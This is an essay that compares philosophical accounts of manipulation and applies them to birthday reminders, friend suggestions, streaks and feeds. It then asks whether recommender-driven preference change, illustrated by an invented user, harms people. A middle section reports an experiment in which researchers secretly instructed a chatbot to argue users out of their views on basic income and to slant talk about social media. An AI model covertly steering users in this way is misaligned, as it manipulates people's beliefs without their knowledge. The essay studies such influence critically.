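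Most accounts of manipulation start with two kinds of influence that are not manipulation. Rational persuasion gives someone reasons and leaves the decision to them. Coercion leaves them only one acceptable option, as a robber with a gun does. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, the philosopher Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised 2026), lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative, including exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure. Some of these work by trickery and others by pressure, so it is hard to find one definition that covers them all.

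### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. The person is unaware of the influence or misled about it, because an assumption that is usually safe to make is false in this case. The influencer must also intend to hide the influence. Manipulation does not have to exploit a weakness or target a particular person, but it often does both, which makes its methods more worrying.

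Two invented cases show how the definition works. In the first, a woman loves martinis but shouldn't drink, and her friends parade fine martinis in front of her. She knows what they are doing, so they have tempted or at worst coerced her, but not manipulated her. In the second, her friends want her to stay sober, which she agrees would be best. They know she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will probably see them, and she decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues call this manipulation, even though she made a good decision, because she was unknowingly carrying out her friends' plan.

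The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that hiddenness is too hard to pin down. He asks whether a government must explain the psychology behind the graphic warnings on cigarette packets. Susser and colleagues reply that it need not, because anyone can guess roughly why the warnings are there. But people would rightly feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol industry had paid officials to introduce the warnings, hoping smokers would take up drinking instead.

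The same reasoning applies to some of Uber's methods. When drivers try to stop work, the app may tell them they are $10 away from earning $330, which exploits people's preoccupation with reaching goals. Susser and colleagues judge that these alerts are not manipulative, because drivers can see their purpose and the alerts are not closely targeted. They would worry if Uber secretly matched the goals to a driver's unpaid bills. They do call it manipulative to show drivers maps that mix current and predicted demand.

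### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes. This develops his 1996 definition, in which a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Under these ideals, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice.

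Shakespeare's Iago is a manipulator by this standard because he fills Othello with false beliefs and groundless suspicions. Even a completely open guilt trip can qualify if it makes someone feel guiltier than they should. Pressure fits the standard less easily, since a parent who buys a phone to stop a child's nagging may have no false beliefs. But the parent may still be making a mistake by acting against their better judgement.

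It is hard to decide who determines what counts as a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers, including Noggle in 1996, go by what the influencer believes, while others use an objective standard. Suppose a man who sincerely believes a safe vaccine is deadly frightens his friend out of having it. Her fear is appropriate according to his beliefs but faulty by an objective standard. A recommender makes this problem worse, because a program that predicts clicks has no beliefs about whether a user's fear is appropriate.

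### Indifference to reasons

In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) describes manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method shows that person any reasons they may have for it. The test is whether the influencing party would still have used the method if it had revealed no reasons.

Klenk applies this test to notifications from Headspace, a meditation app. The messages are not manipulative if the designers chose them to show users why they might want to meditate, but they are manipulative if the designers would have sent anything that increased engagement, even if some of the messages happen to contain a good reason to meditate.

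Under this definition, manipulation is not always wrong. A father who sings a silly song to get his two-year-old into her coat manipulates her, because he does not care whether the song shows her why coats are useful, but he has done nothing wrong. Klenk accepts that much ordinary selling would also count as manipulation. His definition is useful for finding influence that deserves a closer look, but showing that the influence is wrong requires a further argument.

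### Four marks of manipulation by AI

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews definitions of manipulation to see how they might apply to software that nobody designed to manipulate. It describes four features of manipulation (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and explains why each is difficult to use, but it doesn't settle on a definition of its own.

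A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. One way to find such incentives is to draw a diagram of what affects what. If one arrow runs from the system's choices to the user's tastes, and another from those tastes to the system's reward, the system has an incentive to change the user's tastes. A recommender rewarded for engagement over many sessions fits this pattern. It may not act on the incentive, for example because it has too little data to discover it.

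Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. A system can have intent in this sense without having a mind. A researcher could test for it by changing the results of the system's actions and checking whether the system adapts. For example, if reminders about cousins stopped bringing users back and the system switched to reminders about old colleagues, that would be some evidence of intent. A single odd message that the system sent while trying things at random would not be evidence of intent.

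Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It is hard to measure by asking them, because the question can suggest the answer. Harm is even harder to measure, because it depends on what would have happened without the system.

### Three features compared

Social platforms offer good test cases for these definitions. The table applies them to a birthday reminder, a friend suggestion that the platform chose to increase the time users spend on the site, and a streak between two friends that ends if either misses a day.

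| Feature | Hidden influence | Induced mistake | Indifference to reasons | Four marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday reminder | No | No, if the platform believes the date | Yes, if the platform would send anything that brought users back | Incentive, but little covertness or harm |
| Friend suggestion chosen to raise time on the site | Yes, if the platform conceals its purpose | Only if the platform means to mislead | Yes | Incentive and covertness; harm uncertain |
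| Streak | No | Yes, if its purpose is to make a number seem more important than it is | Yes, if the company does not care whether the friends have a reason to write | Incentive and little covertness; harm to some users |

Facebook's birthday reminder works much like a paper calendar, and everyone understands what it is for. When 11 volunteers listed false birthdays on Facebook, their friends formed false beliefs. By Noggle's standard, the volunteers, not Facebook, misled them, because Facebook did not know the dates were wrong.

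Only Klenk's definition makes the reminder suspicious. The predictions that Meta lists for notifications don't include whether the user will write to the friend, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the company would send the reminder even if it gave nobody a reason to write. Still, a user who reads that it is Ben's birthday has learned what they need to decide whether to greet him, so it is hard to see how the company has wronged that user.

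The friend suggestion is more troubling. Suppose a platform could suggest to Ana either Ben, an old classmate who rarely posts, or Dev, a friend of a friend who posts ten times a day. It suggests Dev because Ana will then spend longer on the site. Ana assumes the platform picked someone she is likely to know or get on with, so the real purpose is hidden from her, much as the alcohol industry's was in the cigarette example. Ana's case is hypothetical, since the predictions Facebook lists for its own suggestions concern friend requests, not time on the site.

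Noggle's definition gives a less certain answer. Everything the platform tells Ana about Dev may be true, and she may have good reason to want to know him. Her only mistake is about why she saw his name. Whether the platform manipulated her depends on whether its operators intended that mistake or never considered it.

Snapchat's streak, like Uber's alerts, openly uses a number to keep people going, so its flame and hourglass are not manipulative by Susser and colleagues' standard. But a teenager who sends a photograph of the ceiling every night to protect a count of 412 may be giving the count more importance than it deserves. Two best friends who enjoy having a record of a daily habit may be making no mistake.

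The streak also puts pressure on people because missing a day ends it for a friend too. Some young Snapchat users in the Dutch survey kept streaks but would have preferred not to have the feature. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. Coercion is much too strong a word for these users, who can stop if they are willing to upset a friend. A definition based on hiddenness has no category for this milder pressure.

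The verdicts differ because each definition depends on a different fact. Susser and colleagues consider what the user can know about the influence, Noggle considers the mistake it produces, and Klenk considers why the influencer chose the method. A company could fix one of these problems and leave the others. If it published its ranking formula, its purpose would no longer be hidden, but a message designed to make people feel guilty would still do so. If it then rewrote the message, it might still be choosing between messages purely by how many clicks they get.

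### When everyone can see the influence

The main objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence is that some manipulation seems completely open. Klenk borrows the example of Janice, who has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and keeps telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear. She knows what he is doing, feels terribly guilty and cancels. In another of Klenk's examples, a man competing with a colleague for promotion keeps offering her drinks because she is a recovering alcoholic, and does not hide his reasons.

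Susser and colleagues argue that in cases like these, someone who knows about the pressure still makes the decision. In their view, pressure the person cannot resist is coercion, and a person who could resist but doesn't has acted on bad reasons. This is fairly persuasive in Janice's case, since she can discuss her father's fears with a friend and decide how much weight to give them. It is less persuasive for the recovering alcoholic, whose colleague chose his method because he knew she would struggle to resist it. Describing this as merely offering her a bad reason seems wrong.

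Klenk also points out that, oddly, under the definition a salesman's flattery isn't manipulation if the car buyer sees through it, even though the salesman would have behaved exactly the same way with a more trusting buyer. This could make victims seem at fault for not noticing, and could encourage governments to educate the public instead of restricting companies.

Susser and colleagues have a good partial answer. They distinguish manipulation, which has to succeed to count as manipulation, from manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people. The salesman uses a manipulative practice whether or not the buyer notices. This distinction covers failed attempts to hide an influence, but not guilt trips that nobody tried to hide.

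The disagreement matters in practice because disclosure solves the problem only if the problem is that the influence is hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards a hidden objective, so it tests an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics. A similar label might help Ana by telling her why the platform suggested Dev, but it would do little for a teenager with a streak, who already knows how streaks work.

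### When hidden influence helps

Hidden influence can also be kind. Suppose the software behind a man's feed detects that he has not been in touch with his sister since the spring. It starts showing him more of her posts, because the platform designed it to do so in the hope that he will phone her. He does, and they are both delighted, but he never learns why he was shown more of her posts.

The platform may well have manipulated him by Susser and colleagues' definition, just as the friends who posted articles about calories manipulated the woman who loved martinis. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation can sometimes be justified, but they think it always harms a person's autonomy, their ability to make their own choices, to some degree. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose the furniture for his own flat even if a decorator could do it better.

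The other two definitions seem to give a better answer here. The posts were real and the man had good reason to phone, so the platform did not lead him into a mistake. It also chose the posts because they would remind him of that reason, so it was not careless in Klenk's sense.

Whether a feed manipulates a man by showing him more of his sister's posts depends largely on what he understands about how the feed works. If he knows that software selects posts that are predicted to matter to him, he has little reason to complain that it selected hers. But if he has never heard of feed ranking, he may wrongly conclude that she is posting more because she wants to hear from him.

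Even if a platform can't avoid influencing people, because some post has to come first, its deliberate choices need their own justification, though many will have a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges, which are subtle changes to how a choice is presented, with the example of a crowded underground train where passengers inevitably bump into each other. If a man uses this as cover to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes, he can't excuse himself by saying that some bumping was unavoidable.

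### When nobody intended it

A recommender may learn to change its users' preferences without anyone planning it. This is a problem for Susser and colleagues, who count influence as manipulation only if the influencer intends to hide it. Noggle's account has a similar problem. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes it as centred on the influencer because it defines manipulative acts by what that person intends. If the program has no intentions and its designers intended nothing of the kind, there seems to be no manipulator.

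One reply is that recklessness is enough for manipulation. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that manipulators need not be aware of intending to manipulate, as long as they have an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. That description fits a company that trains a system to raise viewing time, learns that it is sending lonely users ever gloomier videos, and leaves it running. It fits less well if the company had no warning and looked for problems as carefully as anyone could expect.

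Another reply is to use the thinner notion of intent that Carroll and colleagues describe. An auditor could use it to distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident, but not to decide whom to blame. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for their systems, no matter how unpredictable those systems become.

In 2021 Klenk raised the possibility that machines cannot aim to reveal reasons, since most of them could not even understand causes. If so, every attempt by a machine to influence someone would be manipulative, and a definition of manipulation based on indifference rather than intention could not separate a good reminder from a bad one. This worry is now much weaker for chatbots, which can explain very well why someone might want to phone an old friend. It still applies to a ranking model that only estimates the chance of a click. For such a model, it is more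 useful to ask why its designers chose clicks as the target.

### Hidden influence can be weak

People often fear hidden influence because they assume it is powerful. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared it with open argument in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from three American states to use it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into groups.

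For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other participants used an ordinary version. At the end, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
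|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Median words per conversation in sentences naming basic income | 54 | 212 |

The covert arguments might have had no effect on support for the payment, because the interval includes zero. Their effect on the broader measure of attitudes was barely statistically significant.

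The groups differed in how much argument they received as well as in whether the persuasion was covert, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of covertness. The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy. The open conversation was entirely about basic income, and the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards.

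Lack of exposure does not explain the whole difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert arguments shifted the attitudes of people who received them by 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose conversations before the experiment had offered more openings for the subject received over twice as many persuasive conversations during it, but their views did not change more than other participants' views.

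Another part of the study suggests that a chatbot's hidden slant can change attitudes more when people are already discussing the subject. Before the main experiment, the researchers asked participants to talk to the chatbot about social media, and secretly instructed it to be positive about the topic with some of them. This shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert arguments about basic income, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topics differ, but it suggests that the basic income arguments had little effect partly because the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to make them.

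The influence was also slightly noticeable. On a five-point scale of how much the system was trying to persuade them, users scored it 0.13 points higher than the control group did. They were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend.

Whether an influence is manipulative therefore doesn't depend on how strong it is. By Susser and colleagues' definition, the covert chatbot was a manipulative practice, although it changed few minds. The open conversation changed many more, and Susser and colleagues would call it persuasion as long as the arguments were honest. Klenk's test is harder to apply. The chatbot was instructed to change minds in either direction, arguing for basic income with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it. But it did so by giving arguments, which are a normal way to show people reasons.

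These results may not apply to friend suggestions or feeds. To go unnoticed, a chatbot has to wait for someone to mention the economy, whereas a platform can suggest a new friend every time a user opens the app.

### How the law draws the line

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems from using subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" in some cases. The ban applies only when a system materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

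The Act's ban on subliminal techniques resembles the definition of manipulation as hidden influence, and its ban on deceptive techniques resembles Noggle's definition. But the law is much narrower than either definition. Susser and colleagues think a person can be manipulated even if they benefit or would have made the same decision anyway, whereas the bans apply only when there is both a changed decision and significant harm. Harm is also one of the four marks of manipulation that Carroll and colleagues describe.

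The word "purposefully" again raises the problem of intention, although the Act covers distortion whether it is the system's objective or its effect. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before the Act was adopted, proposed interpreting the word through incentives, intent and covertness. Under that interpretation, a system could act purposefully without reasoning as a human does, if it manipulated people systematically rather than by chance. The paper also cautioned that covertness is a good but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation.

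None of the three features in the table is likely to break this rule. The birthday reminder is open and harmless. A streak counter that follows a fixed rule is probably not an AI system in the Act's sense. The friend suggestion might count as deceptive, but wasting a few of Ana's evenings is unlikely to count as significant harm.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act is broader. It has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, and it forbids them from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It applies even if there is no significant harm and the interface does not use AI. It does not apply to practices that the EU's rules on unfair commercial practices or data protection already cover.

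The article does not define manipulation, but it allows the European Commission to issue guidance on practices such as repeatedly asking users for a choice they have already made, or making it harder to leave a service than to join. The first practice, nagging, pressures users without hiding anything, so the article comes closest to the view that manipulation can be either trickery or pressure. Streaks seem to fall outside the Act's rules for online platforms, because those rules concern information that users share with the public, and streaks count private messages.

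According to *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026), the Australian government was moving ahead in September 2026 with a plan to make chronological feeds the default and let users choose whether to turn algorithms on. The plan does not require anyone to define manipulation. It most resembles the view of Carroll and colleagues that people who know about an influence and meaningfully agree to it are not being manipulated. Someone who turns ranking on has at least agreed to it, though they may not know what the platform trained it to do.

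A new default for feeds could have only a small effect on people who have used ranked feeds for years, as happened when researchers switched off X's algorithm. It also wouldn't change birthday reminders or streaks.

A default influences people because many never change it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of organ donation, where registrations rise greatly if people must opt out instead of opting in. Australia's government has announced its plan publicly, so Susser and colleagues would have little reason to call it manipulative. Klenk might, because he says officials manipulate people when they choose a nudge for its effectiveness without caring whether it shows anyone a reason. He would add that this does not make the policy wrong.

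## Whether a preference change caused by a system harms the user

A platform can change what people want without manipulating them, and the change may still leave them worse off. In an invented example, Nina used to have dinner with three friends every Thursday. Her feed began showing her short videos she enjoyed, and over a year she came to prefer spending her evenings watching them to seeing her friends. She now turns down most of their invitations. She is content, and when her sister asks, she truthfully says she doesn't miss the dinners.

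Researchers have not shown that a real feed does this to people, though simulations suggest it could. If Nina's feed did, it would be hard to say whether it had harmed her. On a common view, a person's good consists in getting what they want, and Nina's feed now satisfies her preferences very well. She is happy with the past year, but her earlier self would have called it a loss. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) argues that research usually justifies recommenders by saying they satisfy users' preferences, but has no coherent account of how preferences, choices and welfare are related.

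Whether a preference change harms the user depends partly on which preference changed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes several layers of preference, from immediate wants and practical goals to identity and lasting values. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) gives the example of someone who prefers rollercoasters at 20 and steam trains at 90, but wants physical pleasure at both ages. Nina may value her friends as much as ever but have a new job that leaves her exhausted by Thursday. If she has only found a new way to relax, her deeper preferences haven't changed. The case is harder if she has stopped caring about the friendships themselves.

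### Being glad afterwards

The simplest way to judge whether the change harmed Nina is to ask her now. Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed a similar test for government nudges, based on whether the people nudged would judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew (2023) explains in *Nudging for changing selves* that the relevant judgment is the one they would make with all the relevant evidence, plenty of time to think and no irrational habits of thought. Nina might fail this test if an honest look at the past year would make her miss her friends, but she might still be glad of the change.

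But a change can pass this test merely by being thorough. Pettigrew imagines a government that nudges a man who prefers a child-free life into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, but only because it changed his values. Pettigrew adapts another example from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, in which Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high risk of aggressive cancer at about forty. The risk disappears if she waits three months. If she doesn't wait, she will love her child and won't wish for a different one, but this is clearly a bad reason not to wait.

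People can also stop wanting something because they can't have it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983, republished 2016), the philosopher Jon Elster uses the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If satisfying wants were all that mattered, keeping the grapes from the fox would not harm him, because he no longer wants them. Elster calls preferences that adjust in this way to what is available "adaptive preferences."

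Nina's preference might be adaptive in this sense. If her feed stopped showing her friends' posts, she might assume they had lost interest in her and tell herself, much like the fox, that the dinners had always been dull. But if her friends kept inviting her and she came to enjoy videos more, Elster's objection would not apply, because she could still have gone to the dinners. We would then need some other reason to distrust her contentment.

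Adapting to circumstances is not always bad, either. A runner with a ruined knee may take up swimming and deliberately learn to love it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that the fox differs from the runner because the explanation of the fox's preference has to stay hidden from him. He could not go on thinking the grapes were sour if he knew he thought so only because he couldn't reach them, whereas the runner can fully explain the preference for swimming and still want to swim.

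This suggests testing Nina's preference by showing her how her feed had changed and which of her friends' posts it had left out. If she immediately phoned her friends, her contentment had probably depended on not knowing what she was missing. If she still wanted to stay in because the videos make her laugh, she would have a reason of her own. But she might have thought of that reason only when asked, so her answer would be better evidence about her preference from then on than about how it began.

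### Judging by earlier preferences

Another answer is to go by what Nina wanted before the feed changed her preferences. This works well for temptation. In Pettigrew's example, at one o'clock he wants to spend five minutes on social media, but he knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty. By 1:31 he will again wish he had spent only five. His preferences before and after agree, and the one in between lasts only while he is on the site.

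Many people seem to be in this position. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, cites an experiment in which people could set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Although they were not paid to use the limits, 78% of participants set binding ones and kept them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

Nina's change is different because it lasts. If earlier preferences always had priority, growing up would count as a harm. A woman who found her grandmother boring at 15 and loves visiting her at 30 would have been harmed by the change. So would someone whose feed made them more sociable, the reverse of what Nina's feed did.

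Earlier preferences are not always freer of outside influence than later ones. Nina may have gone to the dinners because she grew up in a town with nothing else to do on a Thursday, in which case her old preference would be the adaptive one.

### Weighing earlier and later selves

Pettigrew (2019) proposes a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, which treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves whose values may differ. The present self decides on behalf of all of them, much as a government chooses for citizens who disagree. For each possible life, the present self takes a weighted average of how much the selves in that life would value it.

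In the adoption example, the man's present self values a child-free life at 12 and life as a parent at 8. If he adopts, his later self will value life as a parent at 128. If his present self gets three times the weight of his later self, life as a parent scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38. The child-free life scores 12, because his values would not change if he stayed child-free. So he should adopt, although his present self would rather not.

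A second example has the opposite result. The man values life as a parent at 128 and a child-free life at 120. If he adopts, he will become gloomier about both, valuing them at 12 and 8. He would prefer being a parent both before and after the adoption. But parenthood scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, and the child-free life scores 120. A decision he is glad of at both times can therefore still make his life worse.

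Nina may be in a similar position. The table gives invented values for her two possible lives, under two assumptions about how she feels after the change.

| | Life with friends | Life with videos |
|---|---|---|
| Nina before the change | 60 | 40 |
| Nina afterwards, if content | 20 | 50 |
| Nina afterwards, if delighted | 20 | 90 |

Without the change, she would have kept valuing her life with friends at 60. If she is merely content afterwards, the life with videos scores ¾ × 40 + ¼ × 50 = 42.5. Different weights could not raise the score to 60, because an average of 40 and 50 cannot exceed 50. The change has therefore made her worse off, even though she prefers her new life to her old one.

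If she is delighted, the result depends on the weights. With the same weights as before, the life with videos scores 52.5, below the other life's 60. With equal weights, it scores 65. The two lives score the same when her later self has 40% of the weight.

This seems better than letting either self decide alone, because it considers how good each life is as well as which one she prefers. The numbers would be hard to get, though. A platform could ask users every few months how satisfied they were with their lives, but someone whose standards had changed might give the same score for a worse life.

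The weights are even harder to set. Pettigrew thinks people must give each of their selves some weight unless they find its values morally abhorrent, but may give less to a self they barely recognise. Before the change, Nina might have felt she had little in common with a woman who would rather watch videos than see her best friend. But she never thought about it, and Pettigrew accepts that people often have no settled weights.

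If a company chose the weights for Nina, it could justify almost any change by making her later self enthusiastic enough. If her later self valued the life with videos at 128, that life would score 62 even at the weights that favour her earlier self. The average also leaves out how the change happened, except to the extent that her selves care about that. In his 2021 paper, Pettigrew considers a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get someone to adopt a child. The parent is later delighted, but to Pettigrew these methods seem incompatible with autonomy.

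### What people want to want

Perhaps some of Nina's desires should count for more because she endorses them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. Second-order desires are close to reflective preferences. An addict who smokes while wishing to be free of the craving satisfies his first-order desire but not his second-order one.

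Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they learn mainly from behaviour, which is a poor guide to those desires. In Brown's example, an observer who sees a smoker light a cigarette cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or is ashamed of having bought another pack. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar criticism of revealed preference in the 1970s.

Someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds may be watching it because they hate it, or may not be watching at all because their spouse has started talking. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about putting work before relationships, which looks the same whether the reason is ambition or social pressure.

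Halfway through her year, Nina may have stayed in on Thursdays while wishing she felt like going out. The platform would have recorded those evenings as successes. Brown's argument gives a clear reason to think the feed was then pulling her away from the person she wanted to be.

The argument is less conclusive about recommenders in general. It shows that what people want to want cannot be inferred from viewing time, but not how often recommenders work against those desires. Recommenders can also support them, as when someone who watches videos to become a better cook gets more cooking videos. To find out how common the problem is, a platform could ask users which recent videos they were glad to have wanted to watch, and compare the answers with what it had recommended.

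Second-order desires can also be less trustworthy than the desires they oppose. Colburn discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. Her reluctance seems more her own than her wish to be rid of it. Nina's wish to be more sociable might likewise have come from her family's idea of a successful life.

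By the end of the year, her second-order desires have probably changed too. Pettigrew notes that they often shift with first-order ones. Nina now likes being someone who enjoys a quiet evening, so her desires agree again. An account based on second-order desires can therefore object to the conflict in the middle of her year, but not so easily to the result.

Brown thinks recommenders can sometimes help people understand themselves. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. Nina might similarly have learned from her feed that she never liked groups very much.

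But people can misread a feed. In one of Brown's examples, a progressive Muslim woman sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women and concludes that she must behave like a conservative, but the platform chose the posts because of her neighbourhood. If Nina saw many videos about living alone, she might decide she was a natural loner, even though the platform had shown them to everyone her age who was awake at midnight. An honest explanation of why she saw the videos could prevent that mistake, which is one reason Brown wants recommendations to come with explanations.

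### Friendship as a good in itself

Some philosophers think certain things are good for people whether or not they want them, and friendship is a plausible example. If they are right about friendship, Nina lost something valuable even if she never missed it. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) notes that people consistently say they value feeling connected to others and having stable attachments. This is good evidence that friendship matters to most people, but it can't show that friendship is good for someone who really doesn't want it.

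The usual objection is that this view is paternalistic. Pettigrew distinguishes means paternalists, who want to help people achieve their own ends, from ends paternalists, who also want to steer people towards better ones. A platform that hid Nina's videos to get her back to the Thursday dinners would be practising ends paternalism, and few people would trust a social media company to decide how many friends they need.

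This is a strong objection to interfering with Nina, but a much weaker one to thinking she is worse off. Her sister can believe Nina is missing out, tell her so, and still let her decide.

Giving up friends is also harder to reverse than giving up videos, which is a reason for caution even if we don't rank friendship above videos. Nina can go back to watching videos within seconds if she regrets giving them up, but if she regrets giving up her friends, she may need years to make new ones, and she cannot replace someone who has known her since school.

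### How the change came about

Every answer so far has tried to judge the change by its result. Ammann (2023), in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, instead asks whether the change came about legitimately. Ammann argues that values are malleable and that only some changes to them are legitimate. AI systems should therefore avoid both causing illegitimate changes and preventing legitimate ones.

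Ammann illustrates the difference with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends several weeks listening carefully. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley has no particular interest in jazz, but a recommender keeps showing videos about it, and after a few weeks Finley is obsessed.

Daniel's change seems fine, Elsa's does not, and Finley's is somewhere in between. Finley did not set out to like jazz, and the company chose the videos largely for its own profit, but Finley could have stopped watching far more easily than Elsa could have left the cult. Ammann judges a preference change by how far people direct it themselves and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

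Nina's case is a lot like Finley's. To judge it, we would need to know whether she could notice the change, question it and reverse it. *Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. A slower change would give Nina more time to reconsider, but she might be less likely to notice it. A monthly message saying that she now watched twice as many videos as in the spring and saw half as many posts from friends might help more than a limit on speed.

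She would need to know roughly why the change happened before she could question it. Reversing it would require some way to change her feed, and friends who still invited her. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly argues that people need meaningful options, an understanding of the consequences, and the ability to refuse, leave or revise their aims. Some of these conditions are outside a platform's control, since even good settings would not make her friends start arranging dinners again.

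It also matters when Nina could have reversed the change. Someone who has fully adopted a cult's values may be free to leave but not want to, so Nina's freedom to change her feed today is weak evidence that the process was legitimate. It would be stronger evidence if she could have changed her feed easily while she still had doubts.

This approach accounts for how preferences change as people grow up better than a rule that favours earlier preferences, and it explains what is wrong with a covertly produced preference even when the person is happy. But it is better at showing whether a system has wronged someone than whether the person is worse off. After a painful quarrel, Nina might have knowingly trained herself to live without friends. Nobody would have wronged her, but her life might still have been worse. Conversely, a feed that secretly encourages a man to phone his sister may do him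 good, even if it wrongs him.

If Nina could easily have noticed and reversed the change, the company is much less to blame. She may still have lost something, and Pettigrew's comparison of the two lives is a more useful way to think about that loss.

### Friends, schools and cities

A defender of recommenders could reply that other people change our preferences all the time. Pettigrew mentions that police recruits tend to become more conformist and that emigrants often take on some of their new country's values. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools deliberately teach fairness and tolerance, and that health campaigns try to make people want to quit smoking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes how love changes people little by little, although no single coffee or dinner transforms anyone. If Nina had lost interest in her Thursdays because she fell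 in love with a man who hated restaurants, few of us would say he had wronged her.

A recommender differs from him partly in scale. A popular feed may affect all four friends at once, not just one person's Thursdays. The dinner then ends because too few people turn up, even though each of them might still have come if the others had. Scale also makes the change harder to notice. An emigrant can compare her new life with the lives of friends at home, but if everyone Nina knows spends more time on videos, her own evenings will look normal.

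The company that runs the platform also knows far more about Nina than she knows about it. It can compare millions of users to find out which videos keep people like her watching, and she may not know that it does this. The man who hates restaurants may know her well, but she also knows him and can ask him why he never wants to go out. Teachers know more than their pupils, but parents and inspectors can at least check what is taught by reading the syllabus.

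A commercial aim is not wrong in itself. The owners of a climbing gym hope their customers will come to love climbing, and most customers who do are glad of it. But an advertising-funded feed can earn as much from an hour that Nina regrets as from one that she values. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* warns that a platform may learn which emotional states increase engagement, or make it psychologically difficult to leave. A good teacher or friend is usually trying to help, so there is more reason to expect their influence to be beneficial than that of a system trained only to increase viewing time.

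None of these features is entirely new. Advertiser-funded television reached millions of people, but broadcasters knew very little about any one viewer. Recommenders combine scale, detailed knowledge of individuals and a commercial aim, and they adjust to each user's responses. This combination makes it less safe to assume that a change they cause is harmless, and it gives outsiders a good reason to check, though it doesn't make every such change harmful.

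The company may not intend the change, or even measure it. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes preference change as an externality of systems that change behaviour, meaning a side effect whose consequences the operator does not bear.

### Effects on the other person

Nina's friends are affected too. Pettigrew deliberately considers only whether becoming a parent is good for the parent. That is a reasonable way to study one person's choice, but it leaves out the other people in a friendship.

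Suppose one of Nina's friends, Tom, is recently divorced, and the Thursday dinners were his only regular company. He wanted to see Nina before and still does, so we don't have to choose between his earlier and later preferences to conclude that he is worse off. Even if the change were slightly good for Nina, it could easily do more harm than good once we count its effects on Tom and the other two friends.

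Tom has no right to Nina's Thursdays. Friends often drift apart, and she would not wrong him by taking up pottery instead. But the company's position is different, because if it increases its revenue by drawing thousands of people away from their friends, some of the harm falls on those friends, much as a factory's pollution harms people living downstream.

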